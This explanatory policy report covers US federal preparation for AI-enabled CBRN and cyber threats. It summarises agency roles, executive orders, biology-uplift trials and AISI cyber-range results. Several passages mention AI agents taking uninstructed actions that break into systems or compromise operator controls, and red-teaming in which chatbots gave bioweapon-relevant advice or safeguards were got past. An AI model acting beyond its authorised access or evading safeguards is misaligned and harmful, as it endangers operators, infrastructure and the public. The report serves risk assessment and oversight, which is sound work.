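# How the US federal government prepares for AI-enabled chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats: the policy options and how they are assessed

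## The threats and the federal agencies that deal with them

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can answer expert questions in chemistry and biology, write software and find security flaws in it. These abilities are useful to students, hospitals and power companies, but they might also help someone spread a disease or shut down a power grid. US federal policy on that danger dates largely from 2023. It relies mostly on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that build the models, and it divides the work among many agencies, most of which are older than the technology. The measures range from testing new models before their public release to planning how to treat the victims of an attack.

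### Basic terms

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes both weapons and the materials for them. The sarin that the Aum Shinrikyo cult released in the Tokyo subway in 1995 was a chemical weapon, and the anthrax spores mailed to US newsrooms and Senate offices in 2001 were a biological one. A radiological weapon contaminates a place by scattering radioactive material, perhaps from stolen hospital equipment, without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon causes such an explosion and needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard far more closely than hospital equipment. A cyber threat is an attempt to break into, damage or disable computer systems, such as an intrusion that locks a hospital out of its patient records until it pays a ransom.

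A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4 was one when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. Executive Order 14409, a presidential instruction to agencies, creates a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Because only cyber capabilities count, a model that gave expert help with pathogens but had mediocre hacking ability would fall outside the category.

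Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to do harm that comes from using an AI model, compared with using other available tools. If two groups of novices attempt the same laboratory task, one with the internet and the other with the internet and a model, the uplift is the difference between their results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, an article on a chemistry test for AI models, defines uplift more loosely, as help beyond the user's existing knowledge. A model that repeats a textbook provides uplift under this looser definition but little under the stricter one, because the user could have opened the textbook.

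Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, or verify customers' identities before unlocking advanced functions. These measures work best while the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model, such as one in Meta's Llama series, publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy and retrain it until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

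### Misuse, accidents and models that act without authorisation

Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, for example by a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service. Harm can also be accidental. An engineer might let a model rewrite a water plant's control software, and an error in the code might stop the pumps. Or a model given one task may break into a system that nobody told it to touch. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, advises policymakers to ask anyone who proposes a measure which kind of risk they are mainly worried about. This is sensible because a measure that works against a criminal may do nothing about a coding error.

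On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling a "control incident", in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools, with little supervision) take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's policies, controls or security measures. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action, so the definition excludes misuse.

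Other policy documents combine the cases. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that six companies signed in September 2026, covers them in a single item. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes that item as internal controls that monitor models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.

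There is a practical case for grouping attacks that people direct an AI model to carry out with those it carries out uninstructed. The same test measures whether the model can break into a network, and defenders have to fix the same vulnerability. The distinction matters more in law. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but the main computer-crime statute generally requires a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. When a model acts uninstructed, there may be no such person, so protection depends on the developer's own containment and monitoring.

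### One technology, five threat areas

Governments built their defences against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks at different times, and organised them around toxic precursors, pathogens, radioactive sources, fissile material and computer networks respectively. Each area developed its own specialists, secrets and laws. A general-purpose AI model can be used across these areas, for example to explain a chemical reaction and to look for a flaw in a bank's software. The Federation of American Scientists describes a mismatch between institutions organised by sector and risks that cut across sectors. It adds that private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in the early development of nuclear weapons.

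The main federal roles are as follows.

- Commerce: the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests commercial AI models and writes guidance on how to test them.
- Energy: the department's National Nuclear Security Administration maintains the nuclear arsenal, holds the classified expertise needed to judge whether a model's answer on nuclear weapons is dangerous, and fields teams that search for nuclear and radiological devices.
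- The National Security Agency (NSA): this signals intelligence agency, part of the Defense Department, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- Homeland Security: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues binding security directives to civilian agencies and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, while the department's weapons-of-mass-destruction staff help states and cities detect CBRN materials.
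- Health and Human Services: the department regulates laboratories that hold the most dangerous human pathogens, and leads the federal medical response to an outbreak or attack.
- Justice: federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases, and the FBI investigates planned and attempted attacks.
- Treasury: the department has the task of forming an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and their repair.
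- White House offices: the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the national security adviser coordinate the agencies, and the Office of Management and Budget oversees their spending.

Executive Order 14409 assigns the cyber duties, with deadlines of 30 or 60 days for most tasks. It assigns nothing to Health and Human Services and does not mention the Energy Department. A national security memorandum three days later included Energy, along with Defense, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, their job under the memorandum is to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. This protects models from theft and sabotage, which is a different task from finding out what a model can teach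 someone about a weapon. The most detailed assignment of duties therefore covers only cyber threats. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, the agencies work largely from older mandates on materials, laboratories and disease.

Even for cyber threats, funding and responsibilities are not fully settled. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations, that Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that it remains unclear who should do what in technical work such as benchmarking.

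CAISI is the closest thing to a civilian unit that covers all five areas, but it is small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press story that América TeVé carried as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The unit hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director.

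Congress has a similar problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

### The main steps since 2023

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which among much else leads to a duty on developers of the most powerful models to report safety-test results to the government.
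- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds it on his first day back in office, and three days later orders a new plan for AI.
- July 2025: the White House publishes America's AI Action Plan, with more than 90 federal measures by the count in a White House statement that 1news.az relayed in *Белый дом*.
- March 2026: the White House publishes a national policy framework for AI, a set of recommendations for legislation.
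- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government testing of covered frontier models before release.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia sign the Accord, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a federal AI task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.
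- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate on the count that Lau and colleagues give.

The change in January 2025 was only partial. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, towards AI security, such as protection from cyberattack. But it also finds that some tasks in the 2026 order resemble tasks in the order that Trump rescinded. The Biden administration also negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies in July and September 2023, similar to those made under Trump, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

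The executive branch took every step on the list before the elections. A president can withdraw such acts quickly, as Trump did with Executive Order 14110, and a company can leave a voluntary scheme. The elections are on the list because only Congress can put a lasting duty on developers. Their effect is still hard to predict. The new majority takes its seats in January 2027, any bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Lau and colleagues judge that the states may move faster than Congress.

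### "Super intelligence" in official documents

On the day of the Accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which tells executive agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy papers. The order, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, does not require agencies to change earlier regulations, contracts or presidential actions. For now, the new term has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing statute. It does not mean a system far more capable than any human, which is how researchers usually use "superintelligence".

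The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition as draft legislation. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can change the statutory definition, and that a broader or narrower one could alter which products existing laws cover.

In the meantime, both the old and new names are in use. CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and the NSA's AI Security Center has become the Super Intelligence Security Center. NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift, which went out for public comment on 24 November 2026, also uses "SI" in its title, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This report uses AI and CAISI except in official titles.

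### From model to attack

An AI-enabled attack has to go through several steps, and each policy instrument acts on one or more of them. A company builds a model, the company or the government tests it, and the company releases it as a service or an open-weight download. People use the model. Someone who means harm then obtains materials and attempts an attack, and the government responds.

While companies are developing a model, the government mostly helps them protect the unreleased model from theft. Testing can show what a model can do while there is still time to delay it or strengthen its safeguards. No one can hold back an open-weight model after its release. If a model stays on the company's servers, the company can still watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Sellers of synthetic DNA, chemicals and radioactive sources can check their customers. Police, detection equipment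 and network defenders may stop an attack. If they do not, hospitals, emergency crews and repair teams limit the damage.

The Federation of American Scientists treats risk as a function of threat (who acts, with what intentions and abilities), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (how much harm follows). Safeguards on an AI model mainly reduce the threat, repairing software reduces vulnerability, and stockpiling medicine reduces the consequences.

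The importance of each link varies by threat area. Nuclear weapons depend heavily on the materials step, because a would-be bomb maker with excellent instructions still needs fissile material such as plutonium. That step hardly matters in a cyberattack, since an intruder needs only a computer, a connection and a flaw that the target has not repaired. Rapid repair must therefore provide much of the protection that locks and licences provide for fissile material. Biological weapons fall in between, because some of the materials are ordinary laboratory supplies and others come from a limited number of specialised sellers. Once a dangerous open-weight model is in circulation, the government can no longer act on the model in any of the five areas and can intervene only at the later steps.

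## How much AI helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Safeguards on an AI model can remove only the help the model would have given. If a chatbot adds little to what an attacker could find elsewhere, securing pathogens and fissile material will do more good than restricting the chatbot. How much AI helps with CBRN weapons is still uncertain, partly because nobody can run the decisive experiment of asking novices to build one. Researchers instead rely on exam questions, conversations between experts and chatbots, planning exercises, and laboratory work with harmless materials. Nearly all the public evidence concerns biology.

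### Tests of knowledge

The cheapest substitute is an exam such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio developed with academic partners. It has 322 questions about laboratory experiments that went wrong, and the candidate must work out the most likely problem from what the experimenter did. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their declared specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. Both models came out in the first half of 2025. Newer models score between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of leading virologists, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

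These scores don't show that chatbots are better virologists than human experts, because the test leaves out all hands-on work. Specialists also wrote the questions in specialists' terms, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or notice when the answer is wrong. Novices who took the test with help from AI models averaged 28%, which is above the experts' average but about half of what the newest models score alone.

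METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a change in what such tests can show. When models scored below experts, developers could cite the results as evidence that a release was safe. Models now beat experts on most biology tests, so developers can no longer cite those scores as evidence of safety. A high score alone does not establish that a model is dangerous, so the question is now what people can do with it.

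### Experts questioning chatbots

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) summarises a New York Times report on biosecurity experts who do this for AI companies. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot gave him dangerous suggestions he had not thought to ask for. The company added safeguards after his test, but he considered them insufficient. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported detailed chatbot answers that combined scientific knowledge with planning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

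The companies have a point under the strict definition of uplift, but finding information also takes skill. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio describes a stark difference between getting one assembled answer and searching for the pieces, probably without success.

Red-teaming is good at exposing weak safeguards but much worse at measuring uplift, because there is no comparison group and nobody carries out the advice to see whether it works. The testers are also experts who know what to ask and can recognise a good answer, so someone without their training might get less from the same conversation.

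### Trials on paper and at the computer

The early controlled trials compared written plans from a group that used a model and a group that did not. In a 2024 exercise for the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with a model and those written with the internet alone. OpenAI ran a similar study of GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. The model improved the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

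*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards.

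The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objects that the multiplier hides a low starting point, since accuracy was 5% without AI and 17% with it. (Those rates give a ratio of 3.4, so the 4.16 probably comes from a statistical model rather than simple division.) The criticism is fair about absolute competence, because novices with AI still got most answers wrong. A threefold rise would still matter if it carried over to work with real materials.

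### The randomised laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) improve novices' performance in biology. Their nonprofit, Active Site, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It is the largest public experiment of its kind.

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models, but no scientific instruction. The five tasks modelled parts of the process of producing a virus from its genetic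 sequence. Participants knew the objective of each task but had to work out how to achieve it, including which materials to pick from an inventory that contained irrelevant items. The developers' misuse classifiers were off, so those filters cannot explain the result. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which the researchers fixed in advance, was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

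| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Easiest core task, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Easiest core task, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Other results were more favourable to the models. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and finished the easiest core task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

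Because so few people completed the full sequence, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62. They put the probability of a positive effect at 85.5%, but this post-hoc analysis deserves less weight than the measure they had committed to in advance.

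The trial was probably easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants had an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. But they also could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and had only eight weeks, which probably made the work harder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies that made the models, helped fund the trial and had a seat on the advisory board. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

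### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At those rates, a trial of 150 people would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and practised forecasters to predict the result. Their median forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

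With actual completion rates near 6%, the trial's result depends on a handful of people. Five of the 76 people without AI finished, which is odds of about 0.07. If AI doubled those odds to 0.14, about 12% of the people with AI would finish, or nine or ten out of 77. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. If AI tripled the odds, about 17% would finish, and the chance of detection would be 73%. For the 80% chance that researchers usually aim for, the true completion rate with AI would have had to be around 20%, three times the rate without it.

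The trial is therefore good evidence against the very large effect that many people expected, but it does little to rule out a doubling. It also tested only mid-2025 models. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, although the forecasters' median prediction for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was 7%.

The delay has practical causes. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR proposes separate trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. This would work for models that a company can still restrict after release, but it would come too late for an open-weight model.

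### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The low completion rates fit an older argument about biological weapons. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words. A person can fail even with perfect instructions, and a chatbot can't feel what their hands are doing. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that AI helps substantially with preliminary research and planning, while most of the later work is physical and specific to the organism. An attacker must also get every step right. With seven steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the chance of completing them all is under 1%, and help with a few steps would still leave it very low.

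This multiplication can also work in the attacker's favour. In Olvera's example, the overall chance of success is 0.8%. If AI made one step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total would rise to only 1.1%. If it did so for all seven, raising the chance at each step from 50% to 70%, the total would be about 8%, ten times the original. Real steps are not independent and the 1.4 is itself uncertain, so these numbers only illustrate the disagreement, which is about how many of the difficult steps AI helps with. The stage-by-stage results in the laboratory trial suggest small gains across much of the work, but those gains did not lead more people to finish.

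SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection. They say the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' lack of practice. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group mastered the easiest core task, which many had thought would be hard to learn without a mentor. It also supports Olvera, because very few people in either group completed the harder tasks.

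There is also some doubt about whether a lack of skill held the AI group back. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the harder tasks. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of them failed at the hands-on lab work. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used an unsuitable approach. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did (41%), compared with 21% under the original coding.

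This matters because bad advice from a model is easier to fix than a user's poor laboratory skills. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They concede that people who chose the wrong materials might have failed anyway, so the hands-on success rate could have been at most 41%. Better advice from newer models is a reason to expect a larger effect in the next trial, but no laboratory result yet shows one.

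A trained biologist needs less help from AI than a novice but can use it better, for instance by spotting an error that would have delayed a beginner by weeks. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to improve the efficiency of a standard laboratory protocol over several rounds of experiments. That was legitimate research run by competent people, and there seems to be no public laboratory trial of how much AI helps experts. METR expects such trials to be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in novel research is difficult to define.

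Biological attacks are rare partly because few people are able to carry them out. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, adds that pathogens are also poor weapons for most purposes, since an attacker can't aim them or control their timing. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are usually cheaper and more predictable, and AI makes planning those easier too. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary terrorists and criminals, but much less so about a person or group that wants to kill indiscriminately.

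### What the developers have decided

AI companies have to make release decisions without waiting for better trials. They use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of dangerous ability at which a developer applies stricter measures. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability as a precaution, although it had no firm proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

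Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, distinguish two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons, and Anthropic treats it as reached. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and Anthropic judges that its models have not reached it. Part of the evidence is a trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, described in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists who wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable. The trial tested experts' written work, so it doesn't contradict a null result for novices doing lab work.

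The companies also applied a different burden of proof from Hong and colleagues, who tested whether they could detect an effect. Hindustan Times reports that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule one out. A sensible company might well apply safeguards on evidence that would be too weak for a scientific journal. METR argues for starting early because filters for dangerous requests probably take months to develop, so a company that waits until a trial has found serious uplift will be late.

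Outsiders have only partly checked these judgements. US and British government evaluators test some models before release, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write some of the relevant laboratory protocols. But no independent body appears to have published a trial that confirms either of Anthropic's conclusions or OpenAI's rating. The claim that models fall short of CB-2 probably needs outside scrutiny most, because it is the reassuring one and comes from a company that sells the models.

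### Biological design tools

Scientists also use biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from large collections of genetic or structural data to predict how proteins will behave or propose new ones. These tools help develop drugs and vaccines. The main worry about chatbots is that they could let more people do what experts can already do, whereas a design tool might let an expert make something more harmful than any existing pathogen or toxin.

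In 2025 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government, concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that the available AI tools could help design simple things such as toxins, but not a new virus. Later work has made that conclusion less reassuring. In August 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that AI had helped compose complete, working genomes for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Scientists still had to build and test the designs, but sixteen of them became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These viruses are far simpler than the ones that cause human epidemics.

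Until recently the tools also required considerable expertise, which limited who could misuse them. In a RAND report, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) examined whether general-purpose models can now operate the tools for a user. They asked seven frontier models which tool suits which purpose, and many scored around 80%, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic research scenario. In two case studies, the models managed to run a design tool or a prediction tool, but most could not do so consistently, and extra biological detail from the user did not reliably help.

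The findings suggest that chatbots are beginning to reduce the skill needed to use design tools, though some is still required. Models available only through their developers' services often refused risky tasks or had their answers blocked, so safeguards made some difference. An attacker would still have to turn a digital design into a physical organism or molecule, and screening synthetic DNA orders is a safeguard at that step. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent acting without instructions has ever started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one.

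Lee and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,100 biological design tools released worldwide since 2019. A federal rule aimed at the largest general-purpose models would miss many of these tools, because a fairly small model trained on good biological data can be powerful in its own field. Executive Order 14409 does not cover them either, because it defines a covered frontier model purely in cyber terms.

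### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. Developers tend to assess chemical and biological risks together, and there appears to be no public trial of novices attempting chemical tasks on the scale of the Active Site study. A model can explain chemistry as readily as biology, and much of the relevant knowledge is in the open literature. Materials are a bigger obstacle than they are for biological weapons. A pathogen can multiply from a small sample, but a toxic chemical cannot, so an attacker who wants many victims must acquire, make and transport a lot of it. At each stage, someone may notice the attacker's purchases, or an accident may injure the attacker. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production site, but its sarin was still impure. However, some toxic chemicals and their ingredients have ordinary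 industrial uses, so they can never be controlled as tightly as fissile material.

Information probably matters least for radiological weapons. The idea behind them is simple, but the material is hard to get. Hospitals and industrial firms hold the strong sources under licence, and a thief would risk harm from the radiation and detection in transit. A chatbot could help to plan a theft, as it could with other crimes, but it cannot supply the source. Better locks on hospital equipment would therefore seem to reduce this threat more than improving how chatbots refuse requests. A radiological attack would probably kill fewer people than a successful nuclear or biological one, but it would require a long, expensive clean-up.

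Producing the fissile material for a nuclear weapon takes industrial plants that only states have built, so a terrorist group would have to steal or buy it. Knowledge of weapon design has long been a weaker barrier. In a 1960s experiment, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. AI might speed up the engineering work for a government that already has nuclear facilities, but there is little public evidence on whether it does, partly because of classification. Classification also largely prevents the public from checking the results of federal tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

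## How much AI helps with cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are much easier to study than CBRN weapons. Researchers can build a network of virtual machines, disconnect it from the internet and tell an AI model to break in. A program can check the result, because the model either retrieves a secret from the target machine or doesn't. An attempt may cost a few hundred dollars, far less than the biology laboratory trial with novices, although building a good test network takes months. Researchers can also compare the tests with real attacks.

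Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that knowledge alone is far from enough in biology and chemistry. The gap between knowing how to carry out an attack and doing it is much smaller in a cyber test, because an AI agent can both explain the attack and carry it out.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, describes two rounds of tests on the same hacking challenges. In the first, people had eight hours and the chatbots available in August 2025. They generally struggled even with AI, which did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the second, the researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful cyber knowledge,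 and a person stepped in only when a process stalled.

The second round had no novices and no control group, so it doesn't strictly measure uplift. But if an agent succeeds on instructions that anyone could write, a novice who can install it gets most of its ability. The first result was out of date within eight months. The similar result in biology may last longer, since a coding agent can't do laboratory work.

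### Simulated networks

The RAND challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each exercise tests only a few skills, but a real attacker has to combine many over hours or days.

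AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

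| Range | Model | AISI's report | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
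| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. The result on Cooling Tower is more informative. That range focuses on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment, and the April version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the range's ordinary office network. An attack on a power or water company could do much more damage if the intruder reached such equipment. The improvement came from a newer version of the same model, so results from a government test of one version may not apply to the next.

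Zero Energy is a much harder range. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models received a goal and had to find their own route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

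*RangeFactory* (2026), published in August, tested attack agents on 1,148 automatically generated ranges and found that they were substantially better at breaking into a first machine than at continuing through the rest of a network. The Astra models may have closed much of that gap, but Zero Energy is only one network, so it cannot show how well they would do across so many different ones.

### How fast the models are improving

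AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each of its smaller, self-contained cyber tasks would take a human expert, and has timed experts on more than a third of them. It then uses a model's success rates to work out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts this length at 16 minutes of expert time for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The time the model itself takes may be quite different.

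In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the length would increase by a factor of about 2.8 at the slower rate and about 5.9 at the faster one. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. METR's results on software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

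Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. As a rough comparison, a task length of 16 minutes in September 2025, when Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, would have grown to only about 40 minutes by April 2026 if it doubled every 4.7 months.

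AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Its tasks were no longer long enough to show where the models would begin to fail. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Without this limit, the success rates are too high to calculate a task length. The six longest tasks have few human timings, so their lengths are uncertain. The length of the tasks that models can complete is clearly increasing, but any precise doubling time for the newest models is unreliable.

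### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI's ratings of its own models rose over the same period. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability, its first model at that level. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, and in September it gave the model that rating.

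A model reaches Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws, at all levels of severity, in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

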